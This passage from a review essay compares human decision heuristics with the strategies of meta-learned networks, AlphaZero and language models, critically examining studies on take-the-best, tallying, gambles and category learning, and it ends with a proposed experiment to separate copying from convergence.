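prediction loss + β × description length.

The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, summed over the ten comparisons. A network that always answered 50% would have a loss of about 6.9 points per task. The description length is the information needed to store the connections, and β sets how heavily it counts. With β at 0.01, the value in the main simulations, an extra 100 nats of storage was worthwhile only if it reduced the loss by more than one point. The method also favours connections of exactly zero, so a heavily penalised network keeps few nonzero ones.

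This is a form of resource-rational analysis, which penalizes an agent's computation. But the penalty here is for storing the procedure that works out the weights. It does not depend on how many cues the network uses, so it does not directly reward ignoring a cue.

### Rankings, directions or neither

Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments. In the first, the cues always came in order of importance, but any of them could count for or against an option. In the second, every cue counted in favour, but the order carried no information. In the third, the network was given neither the order of importance nor the direction in which each cue counted.

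To identify the strategy, they calculated the Gini coefficient of the network's weights, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For k weights, with minus signs ignored, it is

G = (sum of |w<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>| over all i and j) / (2k × sum of the weights).

With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the differences between the six pairs add up to 10. The formula counts each pair twice, so G is 20 / (2 × 4 × 14), or about 0.18. Equal weights give 0, and with four cues a single non-zero weight gives the maximum of 0.75.

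| Weights on four cues | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7 | 0.07 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.18 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

With known rankings, the penalised network's coefficients were close to the maximum, so it used only the most important cue. With known directions, they were close to zero, so it added up the cues with equal weights. With neither, they covered the whole range, and the network combined the cues with different weights.

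These results make sense given what each network had to learn. When every cue counts in favour, equal weights work well from the first comparison, and a network needs to store very little to use them. When the ranking is known, the strongest cue has an average weight of about 1.5, against 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the others, so a network can do fairly well by learning only whether that cue counts for or against. In the third environment, no fixed set of weights does better than guessing, and no cue stands out in advance.

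Take-the-best assumes that its user knows both the order of the cues and their directions, and neither of the first two environments quite matches this. Someone comparing the sizes of cities, for example, knows that an airport suggests a larger city and that it is a strong cue. The network's one-reason choices also involve no search, because two options almost never have exactly the same value on the first cue. The network always calculates a weighted sum, even when three of the weights are near zero, so it reaches the same choices as a heuristic by different steps.

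### Judging aliens

Binz and colleagues then ran experiments with students at the University of Marburg. Each participant saw pairs of aliens in a sports competition, with numbers for several attributes, and picked the likely winner. Everyone completed 30 tasks of ten comparisons and saw the right answer after each choice. They told one group that the attributes were in order of importance and another that higher values always helped. A third group got neither hint.

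| What participants knew | Participants | Average correct | Best description of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four cues | 28 | 68% | Single cue for 23 |
| Direction of four cues | 24 | 74% | Equal weights for all 24 |
| Neither, with two cues | 27 | 72% | Bounded network for 22 |

In the first two rows, the researchers left the network out of the comparison for individuals because its predictions were nearly the same as the heuristic's. When they pooled the participants within each experiment, the network explained the choices better than any competing model in all three experiments.

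In earlier experiments, people relied on one cue mainly when looking up information took time, money or memory. Here all the numbers were on the screen, and most people who knew the ranking still used a single cue. Evidently, people's choices depended on what they knew about the cues as well as how hard the cues were to get.

Each person's best-fitting β also reflected how they made decisions. In the ranking experiment, the network fitted 12 participants better than the single-cue rule did. These participants tended to have a lower β, as though their resources were less limited. In all three experiments, people with a higher β decided faster. The link with speed is useful evidence of this because the researchers fitted β to choices, not response times.

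The comparison with rational models was less fair. The "ideal observer", a Bayesian model that estimates a weight for every cue, assumed in every experiment that a cue was as likely to count against an option as for it. But participants in the second experiment knew which way the cues pointed. A Bayesian with the same knowledge would start out with nearly equal weights too, so the model's poor fit does not show that people depart from Bayesian reasoning. The equal-weighting model was at a similar disadvantage because it had to learn from feedback whether a higher total was good or bad. This is probably why the network, which had learned the directions during training, described people's first choices better.

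In the first version of the third experiment, which had four cues and no hints, a substantial number of participants did no better than chance or only slightly better, so Binz and colleagues ran a simpler version with two cues. The clearest support for the network's prediction that people would combine cues therefore comes from a task with only two.

### Tasks written by a language model

The researchers invented the environment in these simulations. They designed their tasks to reflect real decisions but acknowledge that it is unclear whether their assumptions can be fully justified. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues had a language model write the tasks instead. They call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference.

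They asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to name some features and an outcome those features might predict, such as cloud cover and humidity for crop yield. In a second request, they asked for a list of plausible numbers. Two rows picked at random from such a list give a pair of options to compare. Separate requests produced about 7,000 tasks for each of the three conditions. For the ranking condition, they asked for features ordered by how well they predict the outcome, and for the direction condition, they asked for features whose higher values go with higher outcomes.

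Jagadish and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on each set without penalising complexity. They then gave the trained networks the artificial problems of Binz and colleagues and calculated the Gini coefficient of their weights on the tenth comparison. It averaged 0.34 in the ranking condition, 0.07 in the direction condition and 0.18 with neither hint. Jagadish and colleagues read these values as signs of one-reason choice, equal weighting and a weighted combination respectively, the same three strategies that people had used.

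The order of the three values is right, but the first label is too strong. A coefficient of 0.34 is less than half the maximum for four cues, and weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give a higher one. The true weights in these problems were drawn at random from a bell curve, and four weights drawn that way have an average coefficient of about 0.32. A network that had recovered the true weights exactly would therefore have scored about the same as the one that supposedly relied on a single reason. The result for the direction condition is more convincing, because 0.07 is far below 0.32 and close to the 0 that equal weights would give.

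The training tasks may explain part of this. In the ranking set, the first feature was the best predictor in only 52% of tasks, compared with 44% in the set written without any hint about order. Training on these tasks would discourage a network from relying completely on the first feature. By contrast, the ranking given to Binz and colleagues' networks was always correct.

Jagadish and colleagues also compared their network with human choices from the third experiment, in both its two-cue and four-cue versions. They estimated that it was the best model for 73% of people with two cues and 63% with four, higher shares than for the single-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network or a network trained on hand-made tasks. But neither version gave people hints, and most people did not use a heuristic. For the other two conditions, the only evidence that the network decides as people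 do is the Gini coefficients.

### Whether the environment is enough

Binz and colleagues also trained networks with β at zero, and these only leaned towards heuristics. With known rankings, they tended to favour one cue at first, but many of their later decisions combined several. With known directions, they started near equal weights and moved away from them as they received feedback. Binz and colleagues conclude that adaptation to the environment does not justify heuristics without a limit on resources, whereas Jagadish and colleagues conclude that adaptation to realistic tasks is enough to explain much of human cognition.

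Their data conflict less than their conclusions do. An unpenalised network behaves much like the five-cue learner that shrinks its estimates, whose weights resemble a heuristic's only while it has seen few cases. A network penalised for complexity keeps the simple strategy even after it has seen many. The environment therefore seems to determine which heuristic a learner leans towards, and the penalty on complexity seems to determine how far it leans.

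This matters for the convergence argument because the penalty represents a limit that may barely constrain a large AI system. A system with ample storage would resemble the unpenalised network, which uses something like tallying for a few comparisons and then weighs the cues separately. The difference is small with ten comparisons per task, but it would grow in longer tasks.

Jagadish and colleagues left the bounded network of Binz and colleagues out of their comparison, so it is also unclear in people whether realistic tasks or a penalty on complexity better explains the same choices. They expect that adding limits on attention or memory would help where people depart systematically from ideal inference.

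They also raise a problem with their own method. Language models learn from text written by people with limited minds, so their training data may already reflect human limits. A network trained on tasks from such a model could pick up those limits without any penalty, and its resemblance to people would be weaker evidence about the environment.

When Jagadish and colleagues tried using GPT-4 to write the category tasks, it tended to assign items by simple rules, such as whether two features added up to more than a third feature. Any model trained on those tasks would have learned rules of thumb from GPT-4. The researchers chose Claude 2 instead, partly because its tasks were more varied.

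Even in Claude 2's tasks without hints, 79% of the features rose with the outcome, and the first feature was the best predictor almost twice as often as the 25% expected by chance. Real tasks may have this structure, since people tend to record things that go together. But the order of the features may instead reflect a habit of naming the most important factor first when writing. The researchers compared their other generated tasks with real data, but compared the decision tasks only with one another. Running the same training on measured datasets such as Şimşek's 51 would help separate the two explanations.

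Jagadish and colleagues also gave category-learning problems directly to Claude 2, and the problems that were hard for it were not the same ones that are hard for people. So the network's similarity to people did not come from imitating the language model's behavior, although the tasks may still reflect human limits.

### Learning categories

A network without a resource limit still differs from people on the category-learning problems. In a classic 1961 experiment, Roger Shepard and colleagues had participants sort eight objects, which differed in size, colour and shape, into two groups of four. In Type 1 problems, one feature determines the group; for example, all the black objects belong together. Type 2 depends on a combination of two features, Types 3 to 5 follow a rule with exceptions, and Type 6 requires memorising every object.

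The table gives average error rates for people in a later replication, the network trained on Claude 2's tasks, and a network trained on artificial tasks in which a straight line always separates the categories.

| Problem | People | Trained on Claude 2's tasks | Trained on artificial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| Type 2 | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Type 3 | 10% | 9% | 24% |
| Type 4 | 11% | 8% | 14% |
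| Type 5 | 12% | 9% | 29% |
| Type 6 | 20% | 12% | 42% |

More realistic training tasks helped. Both networks have nearly the same design, so the large difference between the last two columns comes mostly from their training tasks. This is good evidence that the environment shapes how a learner generalises.

Jagadish and colleagues report that the problems are difficult for their network in the same order as for people. This holds for the easiest and hardest types, but the network's averages for Types 2 to 5 are almost identical, while people find Type 2 clearly easier than the three types with exceptions. The researchers also adjusted the randomness of the network's responses to match the human data, which affects the overall level of errors.

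A direct comparison on individual choices used data from 96 adults on the first four types. The network trained on realistic tasks best explained the choices of an estimated 43% of people, and an older Bayesian model of categorisation best explained those of 41%. The evidence for training on realistic tasks is therefore stronger in comparison with the network trained on artificial tasks than in comparison with the best existing theory.

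People also make far more errors than the network on Type 6. Limited storage might explain this, because Type 6 can only be solved by memorising. It seems less likely to explain Type 1, where people make fewer errors than the network. In a separate 2025 paper, Jagadish and colleagues presented a bounded version of their category-learning model, which combines realistic tasks with limited resources.

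### What AlphaZero learned about chess

A second kind of evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess entirely through games against itself, giving it the rules but no human games. Unlike the networks above, it learned from cases that came from its own play, not from tasks written by a researcher or a language model.

Chess players have long used a simple rule for judging exchanges. They count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, and add up the points on each side. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues estimated the piece values implied by AlphaZero's play by finding the weights that best predicted the results of its games from the pieces on the board.

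| Piece | Traditional value | Value implied by AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.5 |

AlphaZero's piece values are close to the traditional ones and lead to the same decision in most exchanges. They differ mainly where the traditional count ends in a tie. For example, a rook and a bishop with two pawns are each worth five points in the traditional count, but AlphaZero's values give 5.63 for the rook and 5.33 for the bishop and pawns. Human players arrived at their values over centuries and AlphaZero's emerged in a training run, so the agreement suggests that the rules of chess largely determine what the pieces are worth.

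But the researchers, not AlphaZero, added up the piece values. AlphaZero evaluates a position with a large neural network and looks ahead through many possible moves. The piece values summarise its results, just as a fitted linear model can summarise the choices of someone who uses take-the-best. So the agreement concerns the environment's weights rather than the rule that people use.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a search for human chess concepts, such as king safety, inside the network. The researchers used probes, simple models that try to predict from the network's internal activity how a human expert's concept applies to a position. Once AlphaZero was trained, probes could predict many human concepts accurately, although nothing in its objective rewarded playing or thinking like a person. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the point in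 training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

This evidence goes further than the piece values because it concerns the network's internal activity. It still doesn't establish a shared process, because a probe can find information that the network carries but does not use to pick a move. A researcher who looks only for human concepts will also miss any others in the network.

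*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's play that are absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network and collected chess positions that illustrate them. They then had four of the world's top grandmasters study these positions, to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

Four players are a small sample, though the strongest possible one. If even they had something to learn, centuries of human play had not found everything that works in chess. AlphaZero acquired human concepts, as the uniqueness premise requires, but it also acquired others. The researchers also point to a difference in goals. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions accurately assuming perfect play by both sides, whereas a person plays against a fallible opponent.

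Chess is also the kind of stable world in which Gigerenzer expects complex algorithms to do well, and a program can generate as many cases as it has time to play. AlphaZero trained on some 44 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000. With so many games, AlphaZero had little need for a rule that keeps variance low, and the premise that people and AlphaZero have equally scarce data was false. Its agreement with people about the value of a rook is evidence that the structure of a game can lead different learners to the same facts. It is much weaker evidence that they would share a heuristic such as tallying, which does best when cases are few.

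## Language models choosing from cues and under uncertainty

Language models are weaker evidence for convergence than networks trained without human choices. AlphaZero never saw human games, so it could not have copied the value of a rook from them. Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, which contains people's choices, their rules of thumb and the psychology papers about both. A language model that decides as people do may therefore have copied a human rule, whether or not the rule fits the model's own environment. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish two ways a model could come to use heuristics. In instrumental use, the model uses a heuristic when it suits its goal and resources. In mimetic absorption, it has picked up heuristics from human data and applies them whatever the task.

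Mukherjee and Chang tested a then-current AI model on versions of the Linda problem. In the original, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it cannot be more likely. When the researchers changed only Linda's name, the model never made this mistake in 100 trials. With new people, jobs and hobbies, it erred in 73% of trials, and in 96% when the question was who had written a paragraph. The logic was the same each time, so the model had probably learned the right answer to a famous question and a human-like shortcut for unfamiliar ones.

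In another task, models switched abruptly to simple rules when the reasoning became too demanding. Mukherjee and Chang took this as a sign that the models were using the rules instrumentally. But people who write about a simple rule often write about when to use it, so a model could have copied the switch along with the rule.

### Which of two things is larger

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters questions much like the city-size task, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten quantities, including building heights and country populations. The researchers also asked each model for the numbers themselves. On average, every model would have been right more often by comparing its own two numbers than it was when asked to compare the two things directly.

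Lehmann and colleagues tested three other cues that might explain the choices: which option is more popular (measured by page views), which one the question mentions first, and which name is closer in meaning to words like "longest". They built a test set in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. For example, a model that scored 60% in the first case and 48% in the second would have a ratio of 1.25.

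| Cue | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | The largest of the three shortcuts in every model, and almost 2 in one of the smallest |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words like "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Rises with model size to about 1.5 |

The models' use of popularity is human-like. It resembles the recognition heuristic, but the models had probably seen all the names before, so a graded judgement such as fluency is a closer match. The models need not have copied this rule from people, since they can learn from texts, as newspaper readers do, that famous cities tend to be large. The effect of order is different, because the position of a name in a question carries no information about the world, so choosing by position could not be a good rule in any environment of rivers or cities.

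The test set shows which cues a model uses, but not whether using them is a mistake. Popularity had a validity of 0.5 in the test set by design, while in ordinary questions famous things are often larger. A person who relied on recognition would look equally biased on such a test.

Larger models chose between strategies more sensibly. When their choices followed their own numbers and not the surface cues, the two numbers tended to be further apart and more accurate. The gap between the numbers made almost no difference in the smallest models (0.04 standard deviations), but a difference of about 0.79 at 32 billion parameters. Lehmann and colleagues point out that falling back on other cues may be rational when the numbers are poor. Of all the results with language models, this comes closest to matching rules to situations as ecological rationality describes, though it is a correlation and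 doesn't show what caused the models to switch.

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. It also made their answers more consistent with their own numbers, though still far from fully consistent. In many of the written traces, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it had recalled any numbers, so the traces are poor evidence of which rule a model follows.

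Relying on fame is risky when someone else chooses the options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, changing how famous the wrong answers were while keeping each question and its right answer fixed. Accuracy changed a great deal. One model picked Marguerite of Valois over the less famous Marie de' Medici, who was the right answer. With the most misleading options, the correlation between being correct and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89. Part of that correlation is built in, because a model that errs on such a question has to pick a famous option, so the changes in accuracy are better evidence that models rely on fame.

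These experiments do not show whether a model follows take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum. Lehmann and colleagues predicted the models' choices with a regression that gives each surface cue a weight. Because those weights can be noncompensatory, the regression could describe either a model that adds up the cues or one that decides by the most important cue alone.

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) studied Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur chose between two products with up to five expert ratings each, and the experts' validities ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. An automated system wrote competing theories of Centaur's choices as computer programs, designed experiments for which the theories made different predictions, and replaced the weaker theory after each round. After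 25 rounds, the two final theories described Centaur far better than take-the-best or tallying did.

The better of the two combines both kinds of rule. It looks up the ratings in order of validity and tends to stop at one on which the options differ by a lot, relative to their differences on the other ratings. If it doesn't stop, it chooses by the sum of the ratings weighted by validity. The researchers then tested how well the theories predicted people's choices in ten other experiments. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose an option, and its square root as a rough typical error.

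| Theory | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Take-the-best | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Theories found with people | 0.018 | 13 points |

The theories in the last row had an advantage, since the system derived them from these same ten experiments. The system also drew each theory's settings for random error from a preset range instead of fitting them to human data, so some of the gap between the heuristics and the newer theories could come from poorly chosen ranges. Centaur's makers trained it to resemble people, so its resemblance to them is not evidence for or against convergence.

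*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with 250 people and yes/no ratings, presents a theory in which people add up the cues, weighting each by its validity raised to a power that varies from person to person. With a power of 0, all the weights are equal and the rule is tallying. With a power of 1, the weights are the validities. With a power of 10, validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become weights of 0.35, 0.11 and 0.03, and the rule always agrees with take-the-best. If this is right, people are spread along a continuum, and an AI model anywhere on it would match some of them.

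### Gambles and unknown odds

Choices between gambles give clearer evidence of non-human rules. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between uncertain payoffs, such as a 70% chance of $100, which is worth $70 on average. They compared the models and people with an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. That agent uses all the payoffs and probabilities, so it is not using a heuristic.

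The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like this agent, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The conversational models had correlations with it below 0.5. People's choices barely correlated with it, at 0.14, and the frontier model closest to people, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 0.42. Frontier models within each group mostly agreed with one another at about 0.9, so models from different companies converged on each other but not on people.

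The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues suggest that these happened to be ones where people depart most from the payoff rule. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle also favours calculation for well-defined problems such as gambles with stated odds. When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, every frontier model became more like people and less like the payoff-maximising agent. The change was large in conversational models and mostly small in reasoning models. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models, as it had in the comparisons of rivers and cities, but affected people much less.

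Ge and colleagues also compared open models that differ mainly in their later training, such as an ordinary version of Qwen2.5 and one trained for mathematics. The mathematical version was far closer to the payoff-maximising agent. Ge and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of model diverge in the stage of training where a model learns from example answers. If so, copying could also explain the non-human, payoff-maximising behaviour. Textbooks contain many expected-value calculations, and a model trained on worked solutions may have learned to maximise expected value from the people who wrote them.

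A study of five older models supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three standard psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and 120 people per test. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs so the models could not rely on remembering the tests.

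In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks without knowing the odds. Two decks offer high rewards but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay less but are better overall. All five language models tested did better than people. Fitting a learning model to the choices suggested that the language models relied more on accumulated past outcomes and chose the best-looking deck more consistently. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which have the same long-run value, whereas GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the one with rarer penalties, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. Different learners can therefore come to prefer different options in the same environment when those options are equally good.

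In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, and players see how many are red and how many are blue before betting on a colour. People staked about 25% of their points when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1. Models varied their bets less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the split. Li and colleagues call the models' betting rigid. But if a win pays the stake and a loss takes it, betting as much as possible every time gives the highest average score, because each point staked gains 0.2 points on average at 6 to 4 and 0.8 at 9 to 1. The cautious bettors may have had a different goal, such as not losing everything, in which case the two groups did not share an environment in Gigerenzer's sense.

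In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players must discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Most of the models did better than people at this too. The study is good evidence that models can make good decisions in a different way from people, but it covers only models from 2024 and early 2025.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated two skills that most such tests combine, gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. The player sees four buttons. One turns red 90% of the time, and the other three turn red half the time. The player has to name the 90% button after 2 to 15 presses, and in some rounds some of the buttons are blocked.

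The best strategy is to keep pressing the available button that is most likely to be the special one. Each button starts with a score of 1. A red result multiplies its score by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green result multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Two reds and a green bring a button's score to 0.65, which is lower than an untried button's score of 1, while three reds and a green bring it to 1.17. A player who subtracted greens from reds would prefer the tried button in both cases, but the untried button is the better choice in the first.

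A player who uses the best strategy names the right button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed 100 games each did so in about 61%, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Across eight models tested with both little and much reasoning, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor evidence-gathering by only 3.0. All 36 combinations of model and setting gathered evidence worse than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one.

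Guiomar and colleagues report that extended reasoning moved models towards human-like ways of accumulating evidence. This suggests that the models use human-like rules, but people are close to the best strategy in this task, so a model that improves will tend to become more human-like whether or not it has copied people's rules. The models' poor choice of buttons is easier to interpret, since it shows that even models that draw conclusions as well as people do not follow people's simple rule for deciding where to look next.

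### Longer reasoning and take-the-best

More reasoning mostly helped in the gambles and comparisons above, which had definite right answers. *Free Energy Heuristics*, a single-author preprint by Alex Bogdan of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, reaches the opposite result for questions without settled answers. Bogdan argues that an agent unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few cues, however much computing power it has. If he is right, a powerful AI system would have the same reason as a person to use simple rules, which would support the premise that hardware changes little about which rule is best.

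Bogdan's argument borrows a criterion called expected free energy from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. From each cue, the agent learns about both the question and its own reliability. In Bogdan's model, learning about the question is a gain. Learning about its own reliability is a loss, because it commits the agent further to one view of how much it can trust its evidence. The gains shrink with every cue. After some number of cues, the loss from another one exceeds the gain, and the agent should stop.

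The conclusion depends heavily on counting that commitment as a loss. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if he scored the agent by expected utility. An agent that cares only about answering correctly has no reason to accept this penalty.

The link to take-the-best is weaker than it looks. Bogdan proves that his agent makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best when the cue weights are noncompensatory, but in that case a weighted sum of every cue makes those choices too, so the match doesn't depend on stopping early. In his simple yes/no model, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings. In his more general model with 30 cues, even the most uncertain agent he reports stopped after five cues.

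Bogdan tests the idea on language models by treating each step of written reasoning as a cue. Unlike the cues in take-the-best, a step may restate the one before it, and a model need not write its most reliable step first. The experiment tests only whether longer reasoning hurts performance, not whether models use take-the-best.

He gave 45 questions to seven models, five open models and two frontier systems. Each model answered every question five times at each of five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited, giving 7,875 responses. The uncertain questions included one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, ethical dilemmas and dealings with unknown opponents. Before collecting the data, he registered the prediction, which required an accuracy drop of more than 6 points. The estimated drop on the uncertain questions was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. There was no such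 drop on control questions with definite answers.

The effect was clear only in the capable mid-sized and larger open models. It was in the same direction but inconclusive in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Bogdan thinks his theory predicts this pattern. However, it is not obvious why the weakest models should not show the effect, since a model with poor judgement would seem to gain the most from stopping early. The 7,875 responses also come from only 45 questions, so they provide much less information than responses to 7,875 separate questions would.

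The main difficulty is measuring accuracy. One of Bogdan's example questions is how to most defensibly allocate a single ventilator between a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old doctor. No answer key can settle this, so the score depends on the scorer's standard. Bogdan describes long reasoning on such questions as drifting between points of view and sometimes becoming less coherent. If the standard rewards a definite, consistent position, a long answer that weighs several positions will lose points even if a doctor would find it more useful. That would also explain why questions with definite answers showed no drop. Testing models on forecasts and scoring them against what later happened would avoid this problem.

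Ge and colleagues found a milder sign that more explanation is not always better. Asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models closer to the payoff-maximising agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Although the payoff-maximising agent is a clear standard, the effect appeared mostly in conversational models, and several reasoning models hardly changed.

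### Ruling out copying

An experiment to distinguish copying from convergence would first have to identify the rule a model uses, for example with the six pairs of invented cities on which take-the-best and tallying disagree. The model should see each pair in both orders, because order strongly affects its choices. It should also have to request the cues one at a time and pay for each, so that the researchers can see when it stops searching.

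The environment then has to change while the wording stays the same. In one version the most valid cue would outweigh all the others, and in another all the cues would be equally valid. In both, the model would get feedback after each choice. A model that fits its rule to the environment should move towards take-the-best in the first version and tallying in the second, while a model that repeats a pattern from its training text should behave the same way in each.

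Even a model that switched correctly might be choosing between two rules it had read about. A third version could make familiar cues point the wrong way, so that cities with airports tend to be smaller, or reward a rule that people rarely use or describe. If a model found that rule as readily as take-the-best, the rule's fit to the environment would explain the choice better than copying would. Invented names for the objects and cues would help keep the model from using remembered facts, but it could still draw on general advice such as "start with the best reason".

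Researchers could also test the same model before and after a stage of training that rewards only correct choices and contains no human examples, much as Ge and colleagues compared versions of open models. Any shift towards a human heuristic during that stage would have to come from the reward, but the reward could be strengthening a rule the model had already learned from human text. To rule this out completely, researchers would need a system that has never learned from human writing, and they would have to give it the cues in some form other than ordinary language.
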